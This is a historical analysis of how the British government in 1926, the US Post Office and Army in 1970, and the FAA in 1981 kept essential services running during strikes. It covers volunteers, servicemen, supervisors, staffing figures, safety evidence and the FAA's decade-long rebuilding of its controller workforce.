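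The version the FAA put into force on 3 August 1981 was less drastic than the worst case. It cut airline schedules to 75 percent of normal nationwide and to 50 percent at 23 major airports, and barred most small aircraft from flying under instrument rules, which require a controller's attention. It relied on flow control, which means holding flights on the ground or cancelling them so that traffic matches the number of controllers available.

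Flow control reduces the number of controllers needed by a larger percentage than it reduces flights, because the FAA staffed its facilities for the busiest hours. For example, a centre might have equal numbers of busy hours, with 60 flights each, and quiet hours, with 30 each. If one controller can handle six flights an hour, the centre needs ten controllers for the busy hours. Spreading the same flights evenly reduces the load to 45 an hour, which requires eight controllers. Cancelling a quarter of the flights as well leaves about 34 an hour, which requires six. The centre then handles 75 percent of its flights with 60 percent of its peak staff. J. Lynn Helms, Bond's successor, estimated before the strike that the FAA employed 2,000 to 3,000 more controllers than it needed, mainly because of peaks in traffic.

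In the months before the 1981 strike, the FAA recertified about a thousand managers who had once been controllers and planned where hundreds of military controllers would be most useful, according to AIN's *Control issues 25 years after Patco strike* (2006).

The forecast was far too pessimistic. The NTSB's figure of at least 75 percent after the walkout was about twice the worst-case estimate. The planners may have assumed that almost every controller would strike, but between a quarter and a third stayed at work.

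### What the strikers had prepared

PATCO expected air traffic to stop almost at once, even though the FAA had published its plan for a strike nine months earlier. *Transportation News Digest* (1981), a press summary in White House files, reprinted a *New York Times* editorial of 19 June that also said a strike could ground most aircraft, but advised Reagan to ride it out. The encyclopedia entry *PATCO Strike* records a telephone poll of controllers that June in which support fell short of the union's threshold for a strike. The union struck only after its members rejected a tentative deal.

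The British unions had the same nine months to prepare as the government but used them badly. The TUC did not get the authority and money to run the strike until an emergency conference on 1 May 1926. It sent out strike notices at six that evening, 54 hours before the stoppage and after the King had proclaimed an emergency. Lloyd George thought the road transport scheme surprised the TUC, although a Labour government had been in charge of it two years earlier.

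The postal workers prepared least, which partly helped them. Their wildcat strike began within a day of the vote, so officials had no date to plan for. PATCO needed years to organize a national walkout, and the FAA could see the preparations.

### Did planning decide the outcomes?

The two governments with long-standing plans defeated the strikers, and the government without one made concessions. But on 21 March 1970, two days before soldiers began handling the mail, Nixon publicly acknowledged that many postal workers had legitimate grievances. He might have conceded a pay rise even with a perfect plan.

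The Army's success in New York also owed much to earlier general preparation. Regular units were already at Fort Dix in New Jersey, sailors were stationed in the city, and the government knew how to mobilize reservists. The improvised parts of the operation went less well. The Navy had to make about 4,000 individual telephone calls to reach its reservists in the New York area, and nobody was formally in charge of the task force's operations centre for the first 24 hours.

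Improvisation worked in 1970 because a substitute could learn to sort mail in a few hours. The FAA could not have recertified a thousand managers in four days, and the British government could not have assembled a week's food after the trains stopped. Advance planning matters most for staff and supplies that take longer to obtain than the public will wait.

Even the mature plan for the 1926 General Strike left gaps. The London docks were still at a standstill on the third day. Officials had arranged to print a government newspaper on the presses of the *Morning Post*, but the paper's typesetters joined the strike, and ministers had to recruit a night superintendent from the *Daily Express*. In both cases the government improvised a solution within days, much as the Army did in 1970.

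Preparation may have most affected whether governments chose to fight. Lloyd George suggested that his government's readiness helped persuade the railway and transport unions to abandon a sympathy strike in 1921, but he was praising his own scheme, and Catterall reports that the unions blamed their withdrawal on the miners' refusal of chances to settle. The contrast between 1925 and 1926 is better evidence. In 1925, when Churchill doubted the emergency organization, Baldwin's government paid a subsidy to avoid a general strike. Nine months later, it broke off talks after strike notices had gone out. By then the Royal Commission had recommended ending the subsidy, which gave ministers a second reason to stop paying.

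## Volunteers and troops: replacing work that can be learned quickly

In September 1919, three weeks before a national railway strike, the railwaymen's leader J. H. Thomas explained why he would not ballot his members. He argued that strike-breakers could not replace miners ("You cannot blackleg the miners"), but that the government could find volunteers to run a skeleton service on the railways (Edgcombe, 2017, *The 1919 Railway Strike*).

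Substitutes also provided roughly a skeleton service in the General Strike of 1926 and in New York's post offices in 1970. Both governments found plenty of people who could learn the basic tasks in hours or days, but those people moved only a fraction of the usual traffic.

### Who volunteered in 1926

During the General Strike, the British government and its allies recruited nearly half a million volunteers, according to Liam Ryan's *Citizen Strike-Breakers* (2022), a history of volunteer strike-breaking from 1911 to 1926. The folklorist Saltzman puts the number who registered at over half a million. Both figures count people who signed up, and Ryan gives no total for those who did a striker's job. Some volunteers served as special constables, who helped the police instead of doing strikers' work. Even if every volunteer had taken over a job, they would have replaced only about a third of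 the strikers.

Before the First World War, employers who wanted to break a strike often hired poor or unemployed men through specialist agencies. The volunteers of 1926 came mostly from the middle and upper classes. Students, clerks, businessmen, clergymen and peers were prominent among them. The government recruited volunteers through committees in 88 areas.

Ryan argues that many of the volunteers were hostile to trade unions and believed the government's claim that the strike was an attack on the constitution, though popular histories tend to portray them as undergraduates enjoying a break from their studies. He also finds a good deal of class confidence among them. As early as 1911, *The Times* had told its readers that an educated man could quickly learn to operate a signal box or a railway engine.

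Voluntary groups did much of the organizing. The Automobile Association kept its offices open to register drivers and cars, and its patrols helped vehicles that broke down. Nottingham's Chamber of Commerce oversaw a regular fleet that carried food to London, along with lace hosiery and tobacco, which were hard to count as essential supplies.

The volunteers' backgrounds affected the work they could do. The National Archives reports that officials considered many of them unsuited to heavy manual labour, so most drove vehicles or worked in power stations. A few helped print the government's newspaper. Volunteers were less useful for unloading ships and assembling goods trains, which took more strength and more people.

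### Trains, buses, power stations and docks

On the first day of the strike, 3 to 5 percent of passenger trains ran, according to the Marxist writers Cliff and Gluckstein. By the last day passenger services had reached about 15 percent of normal, but goods trains were still at 2 or 3 percent. Goods traffic probably lagged because it needed people to load, shunt and unload as well as to drive.

The best evidence of improvement comes from the Great Western Railway, one of the four big companies. The website of the Friends of the National Railway Museum reports that 98 percent of the company's drivers, 99 percent of its firemen and 92 percent of its signalmen joined the strike. The company ran 202 trains on 5 May and 1,392 on 14 May, according to Peart, who writes for the same site. The TUC had called off the strike two days earlier, but most of the company's staff had not yet returned to work.

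Returning strikers can't explain a sevenfold increase in trains. The share of the company's 116,300 employees on strike fell only from about 82 to 79 percent, or roughly 3,500 people, and Cliff and Gluckstein report that nearly 99 percent of its engine crews were still out on 12 May. The company must have got most of the extra trains from substitutes learning the work and managers learning how to use them. Preparation may have helped too, since the same company had claimed only 200 trains on the sixth day of the 1919 strike, a level it reached on the second day in 1926.

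Substitutes probably crewed most of the passenger trains that ran nationally on the last day. About 15 percent of passenger trains ran, but only 1 to 3 percent of engine crews were at work in each of the four companies, enough to run roughly that share of trains. The substitutes included managers and former railwaymen as well as students. Saltzman mentions strikers in Peterborough banging tin cans and kettles at a retired engine driver, who had presumably gone back to driving trains.

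Some of the difference came from regular staff working very long shifts. Railway Work, Life & Death's *The General Strike and Railway Safety* describes the railwayman Charles Morris, who had been on duty for just over 20 hours when he slipped while trying to release a wagon's brake and the wagon ran over his left leg. In Edinburgh, a passenger train with a volunteer driver ran into a goods train, and three passengers died. Volunteer crews could learn to move an engine much sooner than they could learn to run a railway safely.

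The London Underground kept a larger share of its trains running than the main lines did. It ran 71 of its normal 315 trains, or 23 percent, according to the railway history website Railway Wonders of the World. Underground lines were short and self-contained, and the company could concentrate its recruits on a few of them. Newspapers reported that 400 people answered a radio appeal for drivers and signalmen and began training at once. The first service covered six stations in central London.

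London's main bus company also enrolled about 400 drivers and conductors at the start of the strike, and hoped to run 100 to 200 buses on two circular routes the next day.

Volunteers had worked in power stations before. When Liverpool's electricity workers struck in 1911, about 500 volunteers shovelled coal at the Lister Street power station. One of them wrote in a local paper that the city's supply had not suffered, but Ryan notes that businesses across Liverpool reported shortages. During a strike of 3,000 council workers in Leeds in 1913 and 1914, about 200 students worked mainly in gas and power stations, and Ryan considers the volunteers instrumental in defeating the strike. Stoking needed stamina more than training, and one city's power supply needed only a few hundred people.

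Replacing dockers was harder in London, where the work was heavy and crowds of strikers lived near the docks. During the 1912 dock strike there, 300 volunteers had unloaded food and other cargo, and a separate force of 800 had moved frozen meat from a ship. But 100,000 dockers were on strike, so the volunteers could handle only selected cargoes. In 1926 volunteers again unloaded goods, and on 7 May the Cabinet agreed that the army could protect the docks. Ministers wanted to keep regular troops away from disturbed areas and use them only as a last resort.

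### Were the volunteers marginal?

Cliff and Gluckstein treat the volunteers' contribution to the railways as small, and Railway Wonders of the World calls it a legend that the volunteers mastered railway work overnight. The train figures support them, since an industrial country could not have been supplied for long with 2 or 3 percent of its goods trains.

Ryan takes the volunteers much more seriously, but he is mainly interested in their motives and the conflict they caused. He does not measure how much traffic they moved, so his account is compatible with the railway figures. Seeing a volunteer drive their tram could matter a great deal to strikers, even if he added very little to the nation's transport.

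Rail traffic is also a poor measure of whether people were getting fed, because food moved mainly in hauliers' lorries. Volunteers filled gaps among the lorry drivers, so their effect on food supplies depended on how many lorries would otherwise have stood idle, which nobody seems to have counted.

Volunteers probably made the most difference where a few hundred people could keep a whole service running, such as at a power station or on a short Underground line. They made the least difference in bulk freight. Ryan suggests they were also meant to teach workers that others could do their jobs, but this had little visible effect on the railways, where almost every engine driver was still on strike when the TUC gave in.

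### Servicemen in New York's post offices

The American postal workers who struck in March 1970 were easier for the government to replace in one respect, because the work required only basic literacy and the strikers had left the post offices and their equipment undamaged.

The Post Office had a contingency plan for work stoppages, dating from July 1968, but it had not lined up a substitute workforce. *The Postal Work-Stoppage, March 17-26, 1970* (1970), an account by the department's inspectors, contains the instructions they received five days before the walkout. Under these instructions, the department would keep up essential services as far as its resources allowed and, if the strike went on, look into whether it could find replacements.

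The department turned to the armed forces, and regular servicemen started work on the night of 23 March at the General Post Office in Manhattan, the Church Street office near the financial district, and in Brooklyn. Reservists and guardsmen joined them the next day, bringing the number of people the US Army had at work to 18,434. The number peaked at 18,517 on 25 March, across 17 post offices.

The servicemen sorted letters, moved mail between offices and delivered it in bulk to businesses and charities, but they did not deliver to homes. The Army does not give a reason, but home delivery would have meant sending thousands of servicemen past pickets and along unfamiliar routes without supervisors. People who wanted their letters had to go to a post office and ask for them.

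Letters for American forces overseas were stuck at New York's Kennedy airport, so the Air Force's postal service had airports around the country send such mail through Boston, Philadelphia and Dulles, near Washington. Planes then took it unsorted to Frankfurt, where staff who were not on strike sorted it.

Postal supervisors said the servicemen performed better than newly hired civilians would have. But this compares the servicemen only with beginners, and supervisors were unlikely to complain about the 18,000 helpers they had just received.

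### How much of the city's mail the servicemen moved

Postal officials credited the servicemen with the following work. The servicemen did nearly all of it on 24 and 25 March, so the daily averages are the totals divided by two.

| Task | Pieces of mail | Daily average |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting letters leaving the city | 12.8 million | 6.4 million |
| Sorting letters addressed to the city | 4.4 million | 2.2 million |
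| Arranging mail for delivery within the city | over 3.2 million | 1.6 million |
| Handing mail to people who came for it | 3.2 million | 1.6 million |
| Delivering mail to firms and charities | nearly 2 million | 1 million |

The rows can't simply be added together, because the same letter could pass through several of these stages. The first two rows are the best measure of sorting, and they total 8.6 million letters a day, about a quarter of the city's usual daily volume of 35 million pieces of mail.

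That estimate could be somewhat low or high. The reservists did not start work until 1 p.m. on 24 March, and counting only a day and a half of full-strength work raises the figure to about a third. But much of the sorting was "primary", the postal term for the first rough sort, and many letters would have needed more handling before they could be sent on. The 35 million also covers all kinds of mail, whereas the servicemen's first two tasks covered only letters.

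The share of mail that reached recipients in the city was lower. Servicemen handed over or delivered about 2.6 million pieces a day. If half of New York's normal volume was for addresses in the city, which is only an assumption, they got about 15 percent of that half to its recipients. The share was higher for firms and charities, which received bulk deliveries, and zero for households that did not send anyone to a post office.

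A quarter of normal sorting was a respectable result for people who had never done the job, but the backlog would have kept growing without the Post Office's embargo on new letters.

The operation cost the armed forces an extra $2,528,750 from 21 March to 5 April, about three-quarters of it spent by the Army. This was about 15 cents for each letter sorted, when a first-class stamp cost 6 cents, and the Post Office still had to pay for its own buildings and supervisors. The cost per letter would have fallen if the strike had gone on, because the government had to pay to call everyone up however briefly they worked. The total extra cost was less than the $3 million that a single power company could not collect or pay out each day.

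### Could the 35-city plan have held?

The Army's plan for a national strike aimed to provide what planners called "austere" service in 35 cities. It allowed about 1.23 troops for each job to make up for reservists who would be exempt.

In New York, however, only 65 percent of the reservists and guardsmen (16,836 of 26,007) were at work in post offices on the busiest day. The last column of the table applies that rate to the whole plan.

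| City | Workers needed | Troops to mobilize | Troops at work, at New York's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 25,500 | 30,572 | 19,800 |
| Chicago | 7,500 | 10,684 | 6,900 |
| Washington | 5,000 | 5,850 | 3,800 |
| Los Angeles | 4,000 | 4,806 | 3,100 |
| Philadelphia | 3,000 | 3,705 | 2,400 |
| 30 other cities | 48,600 | 59,851 | 38,700 |
| Total | 93,600 | 115,468 | 74,700 |

At New York's rate, the plan would have put about 74,700 people to work, 80 percent of the 93,600 the Post Office thought it needed. Filling all the jobs would have taken about 145,000 troops.

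New York's rate probably understates the share of troops who can be put to work. Post offices there requested only as many servicemen as they could use, and by 25 March the strikers were returning, so some of the 9,000 reservists who did not work that day may not have been needed. In a longer strike, commanders would have had time to arrange shifts and raise the rate. But some troops would still have been unavailable for postal work, since any large force needs people for cooking, driving and administration.

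A bigger weakness was that the plan aimed to provide only modest service. Its austere requirement of 25,500 people for New York was about half the 50,000 needed for full service there. The 93,600 workers in the plan were only an eighth of the 750,000 the Post Office employed nationally. In a complete national strike, a letter from Chicago to Boston might have got through, but nobody would have delivered one to a town outside the 35 cities.

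The plan was much better suited to the actual strike. Most post offices outside the Northeast and the big cities were still working, so troops only needed to get mail moving again in the large cities that everyone else's mail passed through.

Some parts of the plan would have scaled easily to more cities. Every city had its own post office supervisors and buildings, and the reservists lived in or near the cities where they would work. Other parts would have been harder to scale. In New York, regular servicemen from nearby bases covered the first night while the reservists gathered, but many cities had no such force nearby. Liaison officers from Washington carried instructions because the plans were secret and local headquarters had few facilities for handling secret messages. Sending officers to 35 cities at once would have been much harder than sending them to the handful that the Army covered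 in March.

The planners also worried about violence. The US Army's report warns that other unions or local people might support the strikers in a national stoppage, which could make the troops hard to protect. Riots in a city where troops were handling mail would have caused another problem, because the Army's plans for mail and for riots used different chains of command.

The government could probably have kept financial, business and official mail moving in the largest cities for a few weeks. It could not have replaced the national mail service, and the public would have had to accept collecting their own letters until the strike ended. This was never tested, as the postal workers had already gone back when the plan for a national strike received formal approval on 30 March.

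### Supervisors

The servicemen could quickly learn to sort mail because postal supervisors, who had not joined the strike, showed them how and directed their work in every office. The Army's warning order listed the availability of enough supervisors as one of the operation's assumptions.

The number of supervisors also limited how many servicemen a post office could use. The Army reported that post offices based their requests partly on how many supervisors they had, though it gave no ratio. If one supervisor could direct twenty beginners, for example, 18,500 servicemen would need 925 supervisors across all shifts, and a post office with ten supervisors on duty could use only 200 servicemen at a time.

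The British government faced the same constraint more severely. If a clerk missorts a letter, someone can correct it the next day, but an engine driver's mistake can kill passengers, as one did in Edinburgh. A volunteer driver therefore needed an experienced person beside him or along the line, and the railway companies had few to spare. On the last day of the strike, only about a tenth of signalmen were at work at three of the four companies, and 18 percent at the fourth, the Southern.

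Volunteers did better at some unskilled jobs than at similar ones because they needed experienced people to supervise them. A power station could add 500 stokers to one boiler house, where a few engineers could watch them all, but a railway had to scatter its novices along hundreds of miles of track. Ryan reports that when Margaret Thatcher's government considered using volunteers against public sector strikes in the 1980s, officials thought volunteers would be of little use in disputes involving skilled workers.

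### Beds and buses

Both governments had to house their substitutes and get them to work, often in a city where transport had stopped or strikers filled the streets. The London Underground installed 2,000 beds for its volunteers at the start of the General Strike, which let them sleep near their work and avoid passing a picket line twice a day.

In 1970 the Army and the Air Force had to house the servicemen they brought in from New Jersey. The Navy already had people in New York but nowhere large enough to house them. It had to find room for 4,387 sailors and marines, and used ships, a naval station in Brooklyn and an air station. Some reservists ate and slept at home.

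The Navy also had too few vehicles. It borrowed 22 buses, the minimum it said it needed, from other naval units, the Coast Guard and the Army. Most of the drivers did not know New York, so military police vehicles had to lead many convoys. Last-minute schedule changes left some groups late or short of people. The main switchboard at Fort Hamilton, the operation's headquarters, was at times so busy that callers could not get through.

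These were ordinary problems of moving a few thousand people, and none of them stopped the work. But they all took time to solve, which is another reason why only 18,500 of the 27,000 troops were put to work.

### Keeping substitutes away from pickets

In 1926 the government made little attempt to keep volunteers out of sight, and in some cities strikers fought them. On 7 May a crowd of about 4,000 in Hull tried to stop volunteers from enrolling at the city hall, and police charged with batons. Over the next few days strikers there attacked 50 cars bringing volunteers from Cambridge and burned or wrecked trams and trains. The authorities called in the crew of a warship to restore order. In Glasgow about 500 miners tried to storm a tram depot after hearing that student volunteers were staying inside.

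On 10 May miners at Cramlington, in Northumberland, removed a piece of track to stop a coal train but derailed the Flying Scotsman, a passenger express. The train was moving slowly and nobody died. A few days after the strike ended, a group of men killed Frederick Peachey, who had worked as a volunteer at a London wharf.

Most of the country was much quieter than this, but the government still had to protect its substitutes. On 7 May the Cabinet allowed the Home Secretary to raise the number of special constables in London to as many as 50,000. Some of those people could otherwise have driven lorries or shovelled coal. More conspicuous volunteer services needed more police, and trams on main streets were among the most conspicuous.

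The American commanders in 1970 tried to avoid confrontation. They told the servicemen not to discuss the merits of the strike and steered them around places where strikers had gathered. When postal workers met to vote in front of the General Post Office, civilian police diverted an approaching convoy so the soldiers wouldn't arrive during the vote. The Army recorded no clashes between servicemen and strikers.

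Servicemen who met a picket line had orders to abandon their task, leave quickly and report to a superior. Commanders could use the military police on hand only if the local police could not cope. Because of that restraint, a large and determined picket could have turned a convoy back, at least for a while. The operation worked in New York partly because the strikers did not try to stop it, and strikers in 34 other cities would have had to hold back too.

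## Running air traffic control without most of its controllers

When most controllers stayed out in August 1981, the FAA had to rely on people who already knew how to control aircraft, because that takes longer to learn than sorting mail, as soldiers did in New York in 1970.

### What a controller does

Controllers keep aircraft a safe distance apart without delaying them more than necessary. In the 1980s, twenty air route centres handled flights between airports in the contiguous United States, while towers and radar rooms handled them near the airports. Every centre divides its airspace into sectors. The controller responsible for a sector follows its aircraft on a radar screen, gives pilots headings and heights by radio, and hands each aircraft over to the next sector.

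Two jets flying towards each other, each at 480 knots, close at 16 nautical miles a minute. If they are 40 miles apart at the same height and must stay at least five miles apart, the controller has a little over two minutes to notice the problem and turn one of them, while watching perhaps ten other aircraft.

Some people have more aptitude for air traffic control than others, but much of what takes controllers years to learn is specific to the airspace they work in. *Recovery of the FAA Air Traffic Control Specialist Workforce, 1981-1992* (Broach, 1998), a collection of papers by FAA staff, describes the training. Recruits first spent several weeks at the FAA's academy in Oklahoma City, mainly to screen out those unlikely to succeed. Each centre divided its airspace into four to eight areas, and a recruit assigned there then learned one of them. The recruit memorized maps of all the area's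 sectors and qualified on each sector as an assistant, then as a radar controller's partner, and finally as a radar controller. Controllers who moved to another facility had to train again because the airspace was different.

Reaching full qualification at a centre took about three years on average, and some people needed six or more. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1986) gives a pre-strike average of four to five years for all controllers. Civil service rules had made trainees wait a set time between promotions, but the government waived this requirement after the strike, which cut the minimum time roughly in half.

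Controllers were hard to reassign because the work depended on local knowledge. An experienced controller from a quiet airport could not immediately fill a gap at the New York centre. When the FAA tried in late 1985 to move qualified volunteers into seven short-staffed centres, it allowed 90 days to assess and train each volunteer.

### Who did the work

Magnuson's *Turbulence in the Tower*, published in *Time* that August, counted about 3,000 supervisors and 2,000 non-strikers at work by the end of the first week. About 500 military controllers were on their way to major facilities but were still studying civilian procedures. The armed forces could spare about 700 before cutting back their own flying. Butterworth and colleagues put the number of military controllers at 900, probably at a later date.

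Counts of the controllers who stayed also differ. Broach gives 4,669 and GAO gives 3,400. Broach's figure is for "operational" controllers, which in FAA usage included trainees who had qualified on at least two positions, while GAO counted only the fully qualified. Magnuson's 2,000 probably leaves out strikers who came back. Adding them, between about 900 and 1,650 depending on the source, gives a total of 2,900 to 3,650, which is consistent with GAO's figure.

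The supervisors were the most useful substitutes because most had been controllers and already worked in the buildings where the FAA needed them. At O'Hare airport in Chicago, *Time*'s correspondent found 15 people on duty, 14 of them supervisors, instead of the usual 24. Strikers objected that the supervisors were out of practice and would tire sooner because they were about ten years older on average.

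At first the substitutes worked twelve-hour shifts. At the end of the first week the FAA limited control tower staff to 48 hours a week. But W. Curt Clower, an assistant chief at the Atlanta centre, told Butterworth and colleagues that its remaining controllers worked ten hours a day, six days a week, for the following year, so the limit either did not cover the centres or did not last.

The FAA also merged sectors, cutting the number at its centres from 721 to 558, so it needed fewer people but each had more airspace to watch. At O'Hare, controllers kept arriving aircraft 20 miles apart instead of the usual five, which slowed arrivals but gave supervisors who were out of practice more time to think.

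The FAA also created a new job, the air traffic assistant. Controllers had previously handled the paper strips that carried each flight's details, moving them from one position to another as the aircraft progressed. Assistants took over this clerical work but did not control traffic. They could learn their job quickly, unlike controllers, and by September 1985 there were 1,466 of them.

### How much traffic each person handled

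NTSB (1981) reported that by 1 September traffic at Denver's tower sometimes reached 94 percent of its normal level, with 60 percent of the normal number of controllers. On the busiest days, each controller handled roughly 1.6 times as much traffic as before. The Atlanta centre handled 93 percent of its usual traffic in August with about 55 percent of its controllers, or roughly 1.7 times as much per controller.

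Longer hours account for most of the increase in traffic per worker. If everyone at Atlanta had worked 40 hours a week before the strike and 60 during it, 55 percent of the staff would have supplied about 83 percent of the usual hours. Traffic per hour worked would have been only about 13 percent higher.

A national estimate of output per head is less certain. The airlines operated between 65 and 83 percent of scheduled flights over the first four days, averaging 72 percent. About 6,000 people were at work, counting supervisors, non-strikers and about a thousand returning strikers. That was 37 percent of the 16,244 controllers the FAA employed in July, or 45 percent if trainees are excluded from the July total. Output per head was therefore between 1.6 and 1.9 times normal.

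Working twelve-hour shifts, each substitute would have handled between 1.1 and 1.3 times as many airline flights per hour as a striker had. That ratio is probably too high, because it leaves out private flights on instruments, which the FAA had cut much more heavily. The substitutes got through the traffic by working long days and spreading flights out, and probably did not handle many more aircraft per hour than the strikers had.

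Some controllers took on extra work voluntarily. NTSB investigators saw them offering pilots optional services and accepting visual flights at busy airports. The investigators thought these controllers did not realize how much work they were creating for colleagues in neighbouring sectors.

### Rebuilding the workforce

More than 45,000 people applied to the FAA's school within four weeks. Dollars & Sense reported at the time that the agency expected to rebuild the system in two years. Rebuilding it took about ten years, and by some measures longer.

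This table shows the recovery in GAO's staffing and traffic counts. The 1981 staffing figures are for 31 July, just before the strike, and the later ones are for the end of each fiscal year in September. An "operation" is one aircraft handled by one facility, so a single flight counts several times.

| Fiscal year | Fully qualified controllers | Trainees | Operations (millions) | Operations per controller, trainees included |
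|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1981 | 13,205 | 3,039 | 66.7 | 4,100 |
| 1982 | – | – | 59.6 | – |
| 1983 | – | – | 63.4 | – |
| 1984 | – | – | 68.9 | – |
| 1985 | 8,315 | 4,217 | 71.4 | 5,700 |
| 1986 | 9,528 | 3,761 | 74.7 | 5,600 |
| 1987 | 9,798 | 4,186 | 79.1 | 5,700 |
| 1988 | 9,858 | 4,579 | 80.4 | 5,600 |

By these figures, from GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1989), traffic passed its fiscal 1981 level in fiscal 1984. The comparison slightly overstates the recovery, because fiscal 1981 included the first two months of the strike. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation(s) A-83-35 through -43*, a 1983 letter to the FAA, had already put traffic at about 100 percent of its July 1981 level, with about half the old workforce. The annual totals suggest that this was premature, or that the board was not counting all flights. Traffic had clearly recovered by the first half of 1985, when the busiest facilities handled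 7 percent more than in the first half of 1981, before the strike.

The number of fully qualified controllers recovered far more slowly. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1991) reports 10,800 in September 1990, nine years after the strike and 2,400 fewer than before it. Broach dates the end of the recovery to mid-1992, soon after the FAA stopped hiring from the general public. But in 1995 the agency had only about 14,400 controllers in all, so it could have regained its earlier 13,205 fully qualified controllers by then only if more than nine in ten had finished training. That is possible, since it had hired few trainees for three years.

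The FAA believed it had been overstaffed and did not intend to restore the old workforce. It aimed for about 12,500 controllers in 1984 and 1985 and met that goal. By 1985, each controller handled nearly 40 percent more operations than in 1981, and this workload hardly changed through 1988. Part of the increase was due to assistants, and counting them as staff reduces it to about 24 percent.

Overtime explains much less. It rose from 377,000 hours in fiscal 1980 to 908,000 in fiscal 1985, but the increase equalled only about 255 full-time staff. Half of the twenty centres accounted for three-quarters of centre overtime.

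The FAA's reports to Congress made progress look faster than it was. In April 1985 the agency testified that the centres had reached 82 percent of their goal for operational controllers. Five months later, GAO found that only 53 percent of the controllers at the centres were fully qualified.

### Why so many recruits failed

About 1,500 people a year entered the academy's screening courses in the five and a half years before the strike, and about 3,400 a year in the four years after it. Examiners gave the entrance test more than 400,000 times between 1981 and 1992, and the FAA sent 25,277 of those who took it to the academy.

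About 60 percent of the new recruits passed at the academy, compared with 70 percent before the strike. The rest failed or withdrew within weeks. The FAA had expected to lose 35 percent of its recruits at the academy and in later training combined, but by 1985 it was losing about half. It blamed the way the entrance test was administered and the recruits' inexperience. Before the strike, many recruits had been military controllers or had known someone in the job. Afterwards, the agency filled classes with people who had no background in aviation, including a few with the lowest passing score.

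According to Broach's figures, about 11,500 of the academy's graduates from 1981 to 1992 had fully qualified at the first facility they joined by the mid-1990s. That is about 46 percent of the 25,277 who started and, by coincidence, close to the 11,400 controllers the government dismissed. The process was wasteful, but less so than this rate suggests, because people who failed at a centre could often move to a smaller airport and qualify there.

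Among academy graduates sent to centres, 63 to 66 percent of the 1982 to 1984 classes qualified, compared with 80 to 83 percent of the 1989 to 1991 classes. Broach's contributors could not isolate the cause of the improvement, because the FAA changed its screening course and its field training at about the same time. One likely reason is that instructors gave later recruits more attention.

Instructors were scarce because the same few thousand people had to control traffic and train the recruits. The facilities received 3,416 trainees in 1982, up from 701 in 1980. GAO found trainees teaching other trainees, and one controller who had been fully qualified for only eight months was already teaching a second student. In 1985 about half the controllers and supervisors GAO surveyed thought recruits received inadequate preparation before working with live traffic, but their facility managers rated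 the training adequate to excellent.

Rehiring the dismissed strikers could have shortened the recovery, but a presidential directive barred the FAA from taking them back as controllers. A GAO survey found that over 60 percent of the workforce that had kept the system going opposed rehiring them, as did 85 percent of managers at the largest facilities. Some strikers returned starting in 1995, after President Clinton lifted the ban, but by then the FAA had trained a new generation of controllers.

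### Fatigue, errors and what safety data can show

The NTSB found little sign of fatigue in the first two months. Most of the nearly 200 controllers and supervisors it interviewed said teamwork and pride in the job were carrying them through the long hours, but many expected this to wear off. The board urged the FAA to set up a program to detect fatigue. It also concluded that the agency had not compromised its basic procedures in order to keep flights moving.

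The FAA had still not set up the fatigue program when the NTSB carried out a follow-up investigation, which ran to the end of 1982 and included interviews with about 350 people at 51 facilities. Many controllers were still working extended hours, especially when training recruits, and some were tired and under stress. The early enthusiasm had begun to fade. The FAA relied on supervisors to notice exhaustion, but the supervisors were busy controlling traffic themselves. During the 1981 investigation, one supervisor working a heavily loaded position had waited four minutes for help.

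The most reassuring evidence came from recorded operational errors, in which controllers let aircraft get closer together than the rules allow. *Impact of Air Traffic Controllers' Strike on the Safety of National Airspace*, a statistical study of weekly error counts from January 1980 to July 1982, found fewer errors per operation after the strike than before it.

That result is weak evidence of safety because errors often went unreported. In 1983 the NTSB compared stored radar data with the official record and found several cases of aircraft too close together that nobody had reported. Reports came from the controllers who made the mistakes or from their colleagues, who usually knew that discipline would follow. Supervisors who were working traffic themselves had little chance to catch unreported errors. The board judged that the error statistics had "no real value" for measuring safety until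 reporting improved.

Under-reporting also occurred before the strike, so it does not prove that the true error rate rose. The comparison would hold if controllers had reported the same proportion of errors in both periods, but there are reasons to doubt this: fewer supervisors were watching after the strike, and people who had stayed on together through a crisis may have been reluctant to report one another. NATCA, the union that now represents controllers, argued that a rise in recorded errors to 1,887 came largely from rules that let controllers admit mistakes without punishment (NATCA 2011). The union had an interest in that explanation, but the example shows how much an error count can depend on reporting rules.

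The accident record is also limited evidence of safety. The NTSB found that the system had operated safely, but it based this finding strictly on the absence of a significant number of accidents linked to air traffic control. Such accidents are rare. Suppose controllers' mistakes normally cause one fatal accident every two years. The chance of having none in the 17 months to December 1982 would be 49 percent. If the strike had doubled the risk, the chance would still be 24 percent. A clean record over 17 months can therefore rule out a very large increase in risk, but not a doubling.

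The work was also safer for a while because fewer aircraft were flying, controllers spaced them further apart, and airline pilots made a point of keeping a better lookout. The first year therefore doesn't show how the same substitutes would have coped with normal traffic.

The Flight Safety Foundation, an independent international body, studied the air traffic control system for the FAA in late 1981 and judged it as safe as before the strike, provided the agency kept limiting traffic until it had enough qualified staff. Four years later GAO asked the foundation to review GAO's staffing data and survey results. By then traffic was at record levels, and the foundation concluded that the system was no longer as safe as before the strike. GAO recommended new limits on traffic. In 1989 the foundation still considered the system safe but thought the margin of safety was less than desirable.

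Later assessments rely largely on opinion. In 1985, 70 percent of radar controllers said they had to handle too much traffic at peak times. Supervisors thought this was true of 38 percent of the controllers under them, and facility managers thought it was true of 4 percent. Overworked controllers had reason to complain, while managers had reason to play the problem down. The supervisors' estimate is probably the most useful, since they directed the controllers and regularly worked traffic themselves. Most people in each group still rated the system's overall safety as adequate or better.

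### The long-run effect on staffing

A workforce of 14,400 whose members serve for 25 years needs about 580 recruits a year to stay the same size. The FAA hired several thousand people a year in the early 1980s and about 100 a year from 1992 to 1997. Because it had recruited only people under 31, many of the new controllers were close in age and would be ready to leave at about the same time.

A controller could retire at any age after 25 years' service, so the many controllers hired in 1982 became eligible in 2007. The FAA's *2017-2026 Air Traffic Controller Workforce Plan* confirms that the long-expected wave of retirements peaked that year. By the end of fiscal 2016, only 189 of the controllers hired before 1984 were still working, and the FAA expected retirements to fall for a decade.

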